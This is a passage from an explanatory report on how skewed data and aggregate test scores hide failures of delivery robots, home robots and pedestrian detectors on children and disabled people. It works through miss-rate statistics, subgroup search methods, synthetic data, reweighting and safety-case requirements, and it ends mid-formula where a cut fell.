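Delivery robots have put wheelchair users in danger, but the best-known cases seem to result from where the robots wait rather than from a failure to detect people. In October 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship Technologies' robots after Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, reported that one had trapped her in the road. The robots stood in the kerb ramp while waiting to cross, blocking the way wheelchair users get off the street, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Girma (2020) recounts that Ackerman had to force her wheelchair up the kerb beside the ramp. Girma, who walks with a guide dog, also encountered a delivery robot, which stopped about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites earlier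 interviews with disability advocates, company representatives and city officials, which found that pavement robots can bring back barriers that disabled people had long fought to remove.

A robot that stops on a kerb ramp to avoid hitting a wheelchair user can leave that person in traffic. Adding more pictures of wheelchair users to its training data would not change a rule about where to wait. Some blockages don't depend on who is passing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that when a group of Coco robots filled a Chicago pavement in 2026, the company blamed a deployment error that made several of them reroute at once.

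Skewed data are a more plausible cause when someone moves in a way that a model has rarely seen. Hundt and colleagues mention near-collisions with a wheelchair user who travels backwards by pushing with their feet, and they warn that AI systems may also fail people whose gait is altered by a prosthesis. A model trained to predict that wheelchair users go the way they are facing would predict the wrong direction for the user who travels backwards. Adding footage of more wheelchair users could reinforce this mistake if nearly all of them were travelling forwards.

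### Whose homes are in the training data

Home robots learn from recordings of tasks done by robot arms or by people holding robotic grippers. Developers increasingly combine these recordings to train robot foundation models, large models they can adapt to many robots and tasks. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists the public datasets used to train one such model, including DROID, Galaxea Open-World and AgiBot World. The table adds BridgeData V2, using figures from *Exploring Embodied Multimodal Large Models* (2025). A scene is roughly one room or workspace.

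| Dataset | Recordings | Scenes | Recordings per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 | 24 | 2,504 |
| DROID | 92,000 | 564 | 163 |
| Galaxea Open-World | 100,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| AgiBot World | over 1 million | 106 | over 9,400 |

A robot trained on a thousand recordings from one kitchen learns little about how kitchens differ. DROID has the most scenes of the four datasets, although AgiBot World has more than ten times as many recordings. DROID's scenes come from only 52 buildings, according to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that diversity often matters more than the number of recordings, and that a wide range of tasks doesn't guarantee coverage of the situations a robot will meet.

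Developers also have to decide what counts as diversity. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) assesses its dataset by robot, task, object, type of sensor information and simulation. A dataset could score well on all five without including any homes adapted for wheelchairs. Healthcare data have been even narrower. Until *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) combined recordings from 20 kinds of robot, each comparable surgical dataset came from one institution and one type of robot. Surgical systems account for 618 of the new dataset's 780 hours, so it has much less data for robots that help people eat, dress or move around.

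Some developers now collect data outside laboratories. The recordings for *RDT2* (2026) come partly from private homes, where the developers paid people to make them, and partly from places such as showrooms and nursing homes. These recordings should include more of the clutter and unusual objects found in real households. But only people who can do chores can record themselves doing them, so paid recording at home probably under-represents disabled people who would benefit most from an assistive robot.

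Azeem and colleagues point out that some blind people arrange their belongings very carefully so they can find them. A robot that had learned to tidy from other people's homes might put a cup where most people would keep it, leaving a blind owner unable to find it.

The narrow range of scenes is well documented, but its effect on particular groups is not. *RobotValues* (2026) tests vision-language models as planners for household robots, using 8,000 generated images and personas from 64 countries, but it measures which values the models prioritize, such as safety or privacy, rather than how safe the robots are for different groups. To find out whether skewed data make robots less safe for disabled people, researchers would need to test the same robot in disabled people's homes and in other homes, then retrain it with recordings from additional adapted homes and see whether any difference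 in safety shrinks.

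## Why overall test scores hide failures on small groups

A detector's overall miss rate is an average over everyone in the test images, so a small group barely affects it. In the images that Li and colleagues used, children made up 2.94% of the people with age labels. The eight detectors missed an average of 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, which gives:

overall miss rate = 0.0294 × 43.89% + 0.9706 × 23.75% = 24.34%

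That is only 0.6 points above the rate for adults. If the detectors missed twice the share of children (87.78%), the overall rate would rise by 1.3 points, to 25.6%. An improvement of 1.3 points on adults would cancel the rise, and a developer comparing the two versions by their overall scores would see no change. Wheelchair users, at about one person in 1,500, affect the average even less. If a detector went from finding all of them to finding none, its overall miss rate would rise by less than 0.07 points.

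Reporting each group's miss rate separately solves this problem, but the size of the group then limits what the test can show.

### How much a small sample can show

A miss rate measured on a sample differs by chance from the detector's true rate. Testers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For a rate p measured on n people, the usual approximation is:

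p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

EuroCity-Night, the night part of EuroCity Persons, has 68 labelled children. Faster R-CNN missed 33.8% of the children in all the night images, nearly all of which came from this dataset. At that rate it would miss 23 of the 68. The standard error is √(0.338 × 0.662 / 68) = 0.057, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.057 = 0.112, or 11.2 points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 23% to 45%. The same images contain 4,165 adults, and at Faster R-CNN's night-time miss rate for adults of 7.3%, the margin is only 0.8 points. The gap between children and adults is therefore almost certainly real, but it could be anything from 15 to 38 points.

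Halving the margin of error takes four times as many children in the test data. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,150 children, or some 67,000 night images if children are as rare in them as in EuroCity-Night. Li and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results, but this does not reduce the margin because all ten runs used the same children.

A small sample can also make a gap seem to disappear. In dry weather, all eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. In rain, three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors showed no significant difference, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias. But the average gap was slightly larger in rain (21.6 points) than in dry weather (21.3). The published miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rainy images contained only 20 children. If a detector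 misses half of them, its miss rate has a margin of error of 22 points, about as large as the gap.

A tester can calculate in advance how many people a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true miss rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Adults missed | Children missed | People needed in each group |
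|---|---|---|
| 24% | 44% | 85 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

In the last three rows, the detector is twice as likely to miss a child as an adult, but the tester needs more children to detect that difference when the detector is better. Having far more adults than children reduces the number of children needed in those rows by only about a third. The 591 children that Li and colleagues labelled are plenty for the detectors they tested but far too few for one that misses 1% of adults. Wilson and colleagues had the same problem with skin tone.

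### A test with no misses

If a detector misses nobody, the formula for the confidence interval gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong for a small sample. The alternative is to find the highest miss rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding n people in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the highest rate is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

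If a detector finds all 3,000 people in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 0.1%. A single miss would raise that limit to 0.16%. If the detector finds all 68 children in EuroCity-Night, the limit is 4.4%.

These calculations assume independent cases, but video frames of one person are not independent. Suppose a tester films 100 children for one second each, at 30 frames per second, and the detector finds the child in all 3,000 frames. Each child looks much the same throughout, so the later frames add little information. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per child and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.8, the 3,000 frames count as about 124 independent frames, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 2.4% instead of 0.1%.

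Adding training frames from the same drives can do little to improve a model's performance on new streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines models that map lane lines and road edges from the car's sensor data. When one such model, MapTRv2, was trained on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points out of 100 on the usual test, which revisits the training streets, but by at most 0.7 points on streets absent from the training data.

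Poh and colleagues allowed for this dependence by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes when they calculated their confidence intervals. A tester of pedestrian detection could do the same with whole encounters, so that each child counts once no matter how many frames they appear in.

### False alarms from testing many groups

Li and colleagues compared children with adults in 32 tests and found significant differences in 30. When no real difference exists, a test at the 5% level will still give a significant result one time in twenty. Chance would therefore produce one or two significant results in 32 tests, so it cannot explain 30.

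When a tester searches through many groups, a gap in detection between groups may be due to chance. Nine yes-or-no attributes, such as "at night" or "partly hidden", define 18 groups singly and another 144 in pairs. If each of these 162 groups were tested at the 5% significance level, a detector that worked equally well on all of them would still produce about eight false alarms. The simplest safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Detecting the same gap then requires about two and a half times as many people, which small groups are least likely to have. Alternatively, the tester can search one half of the data and check any suspicious group in the other half.

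Very large samples cause a different problem. With the nearly 195,000 pedestrians in the pose audit by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, a difference of 0.4 points between two equal halves would be statistically significant, though it might not matter on the road. They therefore also reported Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that does not depend on the sample:

h = 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁

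Cohen's h is 0.43 for miss rates of 24% and 44%, but only 0.08 for 1% and 2%. A safety engineer should be wary of calling the smaller value trivial, because the system still misses children at twice the rate of the comparison group.

### Test data with the same blind spots

More test images help only if they include the cases where the detector fails. Developers usually split one collection of recordings into training and test data, so anything the recording cars never passed is missing from both. Both sets also go through the same filters, and the filters Li and colleagues used exclude a child half hidden by a parked car.

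Missing labels can even make a detector that has learned the annotators' oversights score better than one that finds everybody. If annotators overlooked a distant pedestrian, a detector that also misses that person isn't penalized, while one that detects the person is marked down for a false positive.

Training and test data also often cover the same streets. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* found that about 80% of the validation images in nuScenes and 45% of those in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, lie within five metres of a training image. In the same study, separating the training and test streets lowered MapTRv2's score from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports that the advantage on familiar streets is modest for a map of 60 by 30 metres and much larger for one of 100 by 50 metres, where the model must detect features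 farther away.

The drop of 3.4 to 6.1 points in driving scores that Poh and colleagues measured on unfamiliar streets in NAVSIM hides a rise in complete failures. A plan that fails completely scores zero, mostly for leaving the road or hitting something. The share of scenes with a zero score rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR, a camera-only planner. In the remaining scenes, average scores fell by at most 1.4 points.

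A separate test set may not reveal the loss. When Poh and colleagues scored each version of a planner on its own test set, as in a benchmark, the difference for the camera-based planner LTF shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3. The new test set was probably easier, since the planner without sensors scored 2.3 points higher on it. A tester has to run both versions on the same scenes to measure the effect of overlap.

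Some newer datasets avoid the problem from the start. The test recordings in KITScenes, described in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), are at least 50 metres from all others. These studies cover road maps and planned paths, so they don't show how much familiar streets improve pedestrian detection scores.

### Searching for weak groups

Comparing groups also requires someone to think of them first, but several methods search for groups that nobody listed. These methods aim to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call these two purposes debug testing and assessment testing. Assessment testing weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in use, so the result is again an average in which children have little weight. Debug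 testing seeks as many failures as possible, so its miss rates can't be used to estimate those in ordinary driving.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find combinations of attributes on which a detector fails. The method first cuts each pedestrian out of the test images. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, then labels each cutout by the person's age, gender, skin colour and clothing colour, and by whether the picture is blurred. A program called SliceLine calculates the error rate for every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranks the groups.

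On BDD100K, a version of Faster R-CNN failed to detect about 6% of pedestrians overall but 22% of those in one group, which made up 14% of the total. Partly hidden bodies, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the groups with the highest miss rates. This is weak evidence that skin tone itself affects detection, because BDD100K has many night scenes and CLIP may label people in shadow as dark-skinned.

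CLIP's labelling errors can hide a group that a detector often misses. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 pictures per attribute by hand. They estimated that only 56% of the people CLIP labelled "young" in Cityscapes, the source of CityPersons, were actually young. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the people labelled "young" and 20% of adults. If 44% of the "young" group are really adults, the detector must miss about 38% of the people who are actually young. The method makes this kind of correction automatically.

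The researchers tested the correction on celebrity portraits with known attributes, using a model that often failed to recognise people in hats as people. It failed on 69% of women in hats. The estimate from CLIP's uncorrected labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The correction can also overestimate the error rate. For one group in a set of railway images, the published figures imply a corrected error rate of about 110%, which the paper reports as 100%.

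The search can miss any weakness that the attribute list doesn't cover, and Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small figures before they began. SliceLine's scoring is a further obstacle for small groups. With the settings they used, the score is:

score = 0.95 × (group error − average error) / average error − 0.05 × (number of people outside the group / number in the group)

For the children in the example at the start of this section, the first term is 0.76 and the second is 1.65, so the score is −0.89. The whole dataset scores zero, so the search would rank children below it despite the 20-point gap. Under the same settings, SliceLine ignores groups that make up less than 1% of the data, which would exclude wheelchair users. A tester can change these settings, but searching smaller groups produces more false alarms. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023)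 adds that such searches require a lot of computation when there are many attributes.

Other methods don't need a list of attributes. They group images that a neural network represents in similar ways and look for clusters with many errors. On the celebrity portraits, one such method, Spotlight, found a cluster of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92%, compared with 5.6% overall. But Spotlight doesn't describe what the images in a cluster have in common, and a developer can't collect more examples of a group without knowing what defines it. Another method, DOMINO, provides descriptions, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found them too generic to be useful. DOMINO's worst cluster contained 64% of the model's errors, which suggests that it was mostly a mix of different kinds of failures.

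### Generated test images

Searching existing images cannot reveal failures on people who do not appear in them, so a tester can generate the missing cases with a simulator or an image generator. PromptAttack, a method that Gannamaneni and colleagues discuss, takes combinations of attributes from a description of the operating domain, generates images of each, and looks for combinations that the model gets wrong.

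*Driving on Memory* describes a planner that receives no live camera images. It uses the car's own motion and stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. Although it could not detect anyone in the road, it scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, close to the 93.7 that the same planner scored with cameras.

The researchers then ran both planners in RealEngine, a simulator with realistic images based on recorded scenes.

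| Test in RealEngine | Planner without live images | Planner with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| One plan per recorded scene | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Car keeps driving and replanning | 72.3 | 88.2 |
| Artificial road users added | 28.1 | 53.8 |

Driving blind was no disadvantage in the first test but a large one in the third. The experiment was small, with 14 recorded scenes and 21 tests with added road users, and it compared planners rather than groups of pedestrians.

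Generated images can also be unreliable for small groups, because image generators learn from collected pictures too. If those pictures include few wheelchair users, the generator may draw wheelchairs badly, and the tester can't tell whether the detector failed because of the wheelchair or the drawing. Gannamaneni and colleagues likewise warn that differences between generated and real images could bias the results. A failure on generated images is a reason to collect real ones and test again.

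### Covering combinations of conditions

Engineers can also look for gaps in the test data before they run the detector. They list the conditions in the operating domain, divide each into a few values, and count how many combinations the data contain. For example, three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three types of road, three kinds of pedestrian and three distances make 324 combinations, too many to cover with real recordings. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as "child" and "rain", appear together in at least one scene. There are 102 such pairs, and each test scene covers ten of them.

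One example of a pair, such as children at night, proves very little, so a tester should set a minimum number of examples for each pair. By the rule of three, 60 independent examples without a miss are enough to support a miss rate below 5%. The images that Li and colleagues labelled contain 71 examples of children at night, which would meet that minimum, but only about 20 of children in rain.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) describes a related procedure that directs testing towards risky conditions and reports which ones the data barely cover. A language model proposes conditions, and an engineer selects those that software can recognise. Each condition has a weight for its risk, and a frame's score is the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it. The tester then examines the frames with the highest scores.

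Hüger tried this on 1,000 frames from a public dataset, choosing 200 for testing. Of the chosen frames, 98.5% had both a risky condition and at least one missed pedestrian, compared with 34% of 200 frames chosen at random. This gap overstates the improvement, because only 366 of the 1,000 frames had a risk score above zero, and the others could not meet both criteria. The detector also missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any risky frame with people in it would contain a miss.

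The procedure has two weaknesses. It identified small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles from a detector's own output, so a child the detector missed completely could not raise a frame's score. Also, none of the six conditions Hüger used concerned who the pedestrian was, although a team could add conditions for children or wheelchair users.

Its most useful feature is that it states explicitly what the test data lack. Of the 1,000 frames, only two were taken at night and only three had glare, and no way of selecting frames could make up for that. Even if a detector made no mistakes in the two night frames, its true failure rate at night could be as high as 78%.

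## Correcting the data, the training and the sensors

When a detector misses too many people in one group, its developers can change the data, the training procedure or the vehicle. The best choice depends on whether the misses come from too few examples of that group, too little weight on those examples in training, or too little information from the sensor.

### Collecting and mining rare cases

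The most direct remedy is to collect images of the people missing from the data. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) gathered 951 images of unusual pedestrians, including children running on the road, mostly by searching the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall". *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) describes a similar collection of images of children, older people and disabled people. Web photographs are easy to collect, but their cameras and viewpoints differ from a car's, which introduces a domain shift.

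Companies with fleets can search their own recordings instead. To build Waymo's dataset of unusual situations, Xu and colleagues used software to check automatic labels against criteria for different kinds of scene. In one batch of 6,391,012 miles, 6,888 miles met the criteria, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The criteria depend on the automatic labels, so a pedestrian the labelling software overlooked is unlikely to trigger them.

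A search like this should look for rare cases rather than merely hard ones. A car almost hidden behind a lorry is hard to detect however many such cars the detector has seen. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), by a Waymo team, describes two ways to separate rare cases from hard ones. One measures how far the detector's internal representation of an object lies from those common in the data. The other trains five detectors from different starting points and picks objects on which they disagree, ignoring those that are more than 50 metres away or have few lidar points. Disagreement about a nearby, well-recorded object suggests that the detectors were trained on too few objects like it.

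The team had humans label 10% of the training scenes and let software label the rest. The resulting detector had an average precision of 43.6 on large vehicles, compared with 60.2 when humans had labelled everything. The score rose to 57.1 when humans labelled another 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of the remainder, that the team chose for their rarity. Labelling twice as many closed the gap. Selecting the detector's worst errors for labelling instead turned up mostly hard cases and improved precision on large vehicles only slightly.

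These results cover only vehicles. If the lidar filter were applied to pedestrians, a cut-off suited to adults would discard many examples of children as too hard, because children return fewer laser points. *VLMine* (2024), which searches recordings with a vision-language model, treats short pedestrians as rare because driving benchmarks lack finer labels.

Targeted selection does not replace a large dataset. In *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) trained a lidar detector on a fifth of nuScenes and chose half of that fifth to include more bicycles and motorcycles. The table gives average precision.

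| Training data | Bicycles | Motorcycles | Pedestrians | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 7.5 | 31.1 | 73.2 | 59.7 |
| 20%, half of it targeted | 11.2 | 34.6 | 72.9 | 58.1 |
| All of it | 37.4 | 55.3 | 83.6 | 66.2 |

Targeting which examples to label gained 3.7 points on bicycles for the same amount of labelling. Using the whole dataset gained almost 30 points, although bicycles make up about the same share of the whole dataset as of the random fifth. The detector mainly lacked examples, and choosing them well made up for only a small part of the shortage.

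### Relabelling

Relabelling can recover people who appear in the images but are missing from the labels. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes a semi-automated method in which a detector proposes boxes that disagree with the existing labels, and reviewers answer short questions about each one. The KITTI images used for the test had 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels. Proposals from YOLOX uncovered at most 186 of them, and those from Cascade R-CNN at most 260. Reviewers are never asked about a child whom the detector misses, so the corrected data can still lack labels for the kinds of people that detectors tend to miss.

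Having people search every image avoids this but takes much longer. The most careful checks took about 125 seconds of annotators' time per box, on top of the time spent drawing it. At that rate, checking the 109,777 people labelled in BDD100K would take about 3,800 hours. A faster check took 38 seconds per box but introduced several hundred new errors. The study counted label errors and did not measure how much a detector improves when trained on the corrected labels.

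### Synthetic scenes

Developers can also create scenes that are missing from their data. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a way to insert virtual pedestrians into real street images and match their lighting to the scene. Keeping the real background matters because models trained only on synthetic images do much worse on real ones, according to the paper.

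Newer methods generate whole videos. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with the labelled layout of a real scene, including its lanes and the positions of its road users. A language model rewrote the scene's description for rain, fog, snow or night, and a video model generated a video of the new version. A vision-language model then rejected clips with visible faults.

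They added these videos to 2,000 real clips and trained a lane detector on the mixture. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false detections, rose from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain and from 0.524 to 0.573 in fog. Simple image filters that imitate bad weather achieved about half that gain, reaching 0.483 in rain and 0.551 in fog. The generated videos helped less as real data grew, with the improvement in fog falling from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000. Vehicle detection improved in most tests, but some scores fell slightly when the mixture had as many synthetic clips as real ones.

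The published object-detection results cover vehicles, not pedestrians. The method also keeps the original layout, so it can make a sunny recording of a child foggy, but it can't add a wheelchair user to a dataset that has none.

Synthetic images have had mixed results for rarer content. In one test from *NavAble* (2026), a dataset for helping blind people find their way, they lowered a model's average score from 60.9 to 53.8. Its score on handrails fell from 39.8 to 18.6, while its score on lifts rose from 72.9 to 81.6. A second model built on the same network improved on handrails. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025), synthetic images helped a model recognise most of the rare attributes tested, but using very large numbers of these images did not help consistently. Developers therefore have to check the effect on each group again for every new model.

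### Generative driving simulators

A driving world model generates what would happen next if the car took a given path. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large collection of videos. It produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can control the car's path, the other road users, the weather and the time of day. Waymo's examples include an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, which its cars might never record. The announcement gives no figures for how much training on this generated data improves detection or driving.

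World models inherit skew from their training data. Ordinary driving logs contain almost no crashes, because drivers resolve most dangerous situations in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect on two published models, Vista and GEM, using 100 dashcam recordings that ended in a collision. Given the scene half a second before impact and the path the car actually took, the models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively. In other cases, the simulated car left its prescribed path or the other vehicle vanished.

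A new model, trained on a roughly even mixture of accident footage and routine driving, generated the collision in 86% of cases. On 50 harmless clips from the same source as the accident footage, it generated a crash in 8%, compared with 2% for the older models. Some increase in false alarms seems acceptable to get a simulator that can show a crash at all.

Video models used as driving simulators can generate even ordinary events at the wrong frequency. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven video models each generate 16 continuations of each of 200 recorded scenes, and measured quantities such as the distance to the car in front. If the real outcome and the 16 generated ones came from the same distribution, the real value would be the lowest or highest of the 17 in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. It was the lowest or highest in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. Developers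 can still use such simulators to create difficult scenes, but a failure rate measured in a simulator may differ greatly from the rate on the road.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also give rare examples more influence on training without changing the data. Oversampling shows these examples to the model more often. Reweighting multiplies their loss, which has much the same effect on average. If children make up 3% of the people in the data, a weight of about 32 gives them as much influence as the adults.

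Worst-group training changes the objective itself. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, the training program tracks each group's loss and keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss. Suppose training could produce three detectors, and let the loss again be the miss rate.

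| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Average with 3% children | Average with equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 50% | 10.2% | 29.5% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10.6% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 18% | 24% | 18.2% | 21% | 24% |

Ordinary training selects A, equal weighting selects B and worst-group training selects C. Choosing C can mean missing more people overall. In a group of 1,000 people that includes 30 children, C finds about two more children than B but misses about 78 more adults.

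Neither method adds information. A weight of 1,500 would give the 60 or so wheelchair users in the six driving datasets described earlier as much influence as everyone else combined, but a large network can memorise them. Their training loss falls almost to zero, so multiplying it by 1,500 changes very little, and the detector may still miss wheelchair users who were not in the training data. Training on thousands of frames of the same three wheelchairs in one car park has the same weakness. A large weight also magnifies labelling errors, since one wrong box would count 1,500 times.

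There is little evidence on reweighting in pedestrian detection. Tripling the weight on dark-skinned people only slightly narrowed the gap that Wilson and colleagues measured. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which concerns machine learning in general, cites cases where reweighting reduced false negatives for groups whose risk a model had underestimated. It also notes that such corrections often reduce overall performance and that it is hard to predict when they will work.

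Two other methods are meant to help a model learn from few examples. Augmentation makes altered copies of the images, for instance with different colours or added blur. In *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025), both light and heavy augmentation lowered the overall score, and recall was 42.3% with the light version and 38.9% with the heavy one. In the example shown, however, the model trained with light augmentation found pedestrians obscured by snow whom the original model had missed. The other method uses models already trained on much larger image collections. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines two such models with a detector that uses camera and lidar data, and reports large gains on rare kinds of object, a problem it illustrates with construction workers.

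### Lower thresholds and false braking

Lowering the confidence threshold requires no retraining and can narrow a gap between groups, as it did for one of the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested.

A lower threshold also produces more false boxes. If it produces a false pedestrian in one frame out of 10,000, that is one every 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Developers can require a box to appear in three successive frames before the car brakes. This removes most isolated errors but delays braking by two frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

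*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports the same trade-off in a test using recordings from a van that a human drove slowly towards a pedestrian dummy. The paper's new model and Vista each chose between continuing and braking. At 30 moments after the dummy had begun to cross, the new model always chose to brake, while Vista did so only 30% of the time. At 30 moments before the crossing, the new model chose to brake unnecessarily three times and Vista never did. All three false alarms came just before the dummy moved, so braking would have done little harm here. On a busy street, where people often stand at the kerb without crossing, the same caution could cause frequent needless braking.

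### More sensors and lower speeds

A second sensor helps most when it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose a camera system misses 40% of children and a lidar system misses 20%. If the misses are independent and the car accepts a detection from either system, it misses 8%. If lidar misses only children whom the camera also misses, the car still misses 20%. Accepting a detection from either system also means accepting the false detections of both. Requiring the two systems to agree would remove many of these, but if the misses are independent, the car would then miss 52% of children.

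Each new sensor also needs its own training data, which can be skewed too. Jiang and colleagues studied a lidar detector that, when trained with all the labels, scored 90.0 on ordinary vehicles and 60.2 on large ones, which made up less than 4% of the total.

Thermal cameras detect heat, so they can find people in the dark without headlights. Developers may therefore record thermal data mainly at night, when people are usually warmer than the road. A detector trained on those recordings could fail on a hot afternoon, when the tarmac may be as warm as a person's clothing. Real thermal images can also be scarce. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* added artificial ones by converting colour photographs, but any group missing from the photographs is also missing from the converted images.

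Driving more slowly helps whatever the cause of the misses. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. A child appears more than twice as tall in the image at 9 metres as at 21 metres. If the detector first finds the child at 15 metres, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits the child at about 32 km/h. Driving a kilometre takes 120 seconds at 30 km/h instead of 72 at 50 km/h. A developer can also exclude such streets from the operating domain.

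### Equal miss rates or a minimum for everyone

Helping one group does not have to harm another. In the Waymo experiment, mining rare vehicles left the score for ordinary ones at about 90, as high as with full human labelling. When Tsujimoto selected more bicycles and motorcycles, the scores for trailers and traffic cones also rose, while the score for buses fell by 1.6 points. Losses are more likely when the labelling budget is fixed, because every image chosen for one group takes the place of another image. Lower thresholds instead shift risk from pedestrians to the car's passengers and the drivers behind.

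A developer who aims for equal miss rates can reach them without helping anyone. In the test by Li and colleagues, randomly deleting 34% of YOLOX's correct boxes around adults would raise its miss rate for adults to its rate for children. About 5,800 more adults in those images would go undetected, and no more children would be found. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Worst-group training is less prone to this problem because making adults worse off never improves the worst group's score. But it doesn't penalize harm to adults as long as their miss rate stays below the worst group's. In the table above, detector C could miss 24% of adults instead of 18% without changing its worst-group score.

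For safety, a better target is a minimum standard for every group, with the best average performance that the standard allows:

minimise the average loss, subject to: miss rate of group g ≤ limit, for every g

Deleting correct boxes around adults can't help a detector meet this target. The gap between groups is still a useful sign that the data or training needs attention, but closing it is no longer the goal. How much the developer gives up elsewhere depends on the limit. At 30%, detectors B and C pass, and B has the better average. At 25%, only C passes, even though it misses more adults. At 20%, all three fail, and the developer needs better data, another sensor or a slower car.

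## How a safety case argues that the data are good enough

A developer who sets a miss-rate limit for every group has to justify the limit and show that the detector meets it. The safety case is the written argument for both. To build it, the developer starts from a hazard, such as a car that fails to slow for a child, and derives requirements for the vehicle, the detector and the data, refining them until each is specific enough to check.

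### From missed stop signs to a share of frames

Hawkins's stop-sign example, published by the British standards body BSI, applies ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Hawkins describes the steps leading to the example's main requirement, that the stop sign be detected in 95% of frames within 80 metres, but leaves out the arithmetic, so the next paragraph uses invented numbers.

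Suppose a car meets 40 stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the safety analysts tolerate one missed sign per 100,000 miles. That allows one miss in 4,000 signs. At 72 km/h the car travels 20 metres a second, so if it must start braking 60 metres from the sign, it has one second to detect the sign after passing the 80-metre mark. A system that processes ten frames a second gets ten frames in that time. To avoid braking for false detections, the software acts only when it finds the sign in at least six of them. If misses are independent, a detector that succeeds in 95% of frames will find the sign in fewer than six about once in 15,700 signs, which meets the target, but one that succeeds in 90% will fall short about once in 610 signs and fail to meet it.

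Hawkins adds a requirement on false detections and another on position. The detector must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a misplaced sign may seem to apply to the car when it applies only to traffic leaving the motorway. The developers then replace all three requirements with one measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must meet it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

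A single average precision threshold can hide extra misses, because a detector can make up for them by drawing tighter boxes. Hawkins requires the developers to justify that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. But AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning by Hawkins and colleagues, warns that systems judged mainly on a single measure can pass and still behave in unintended ways. Keeping the 95% figure as a separate test would be safer.

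### When the misses fall on the same people

The calculation for stop signs assumed that each miss was independent of the last. If the misses cluster, the same 95% can mean something very different. Let q be the share of frames in which the detector misses a particular person during one encounter. Treating the frames within an encounter as independent once q is known:

chance of missing someone in all ten frames = average of q¹⁰ over all encounters

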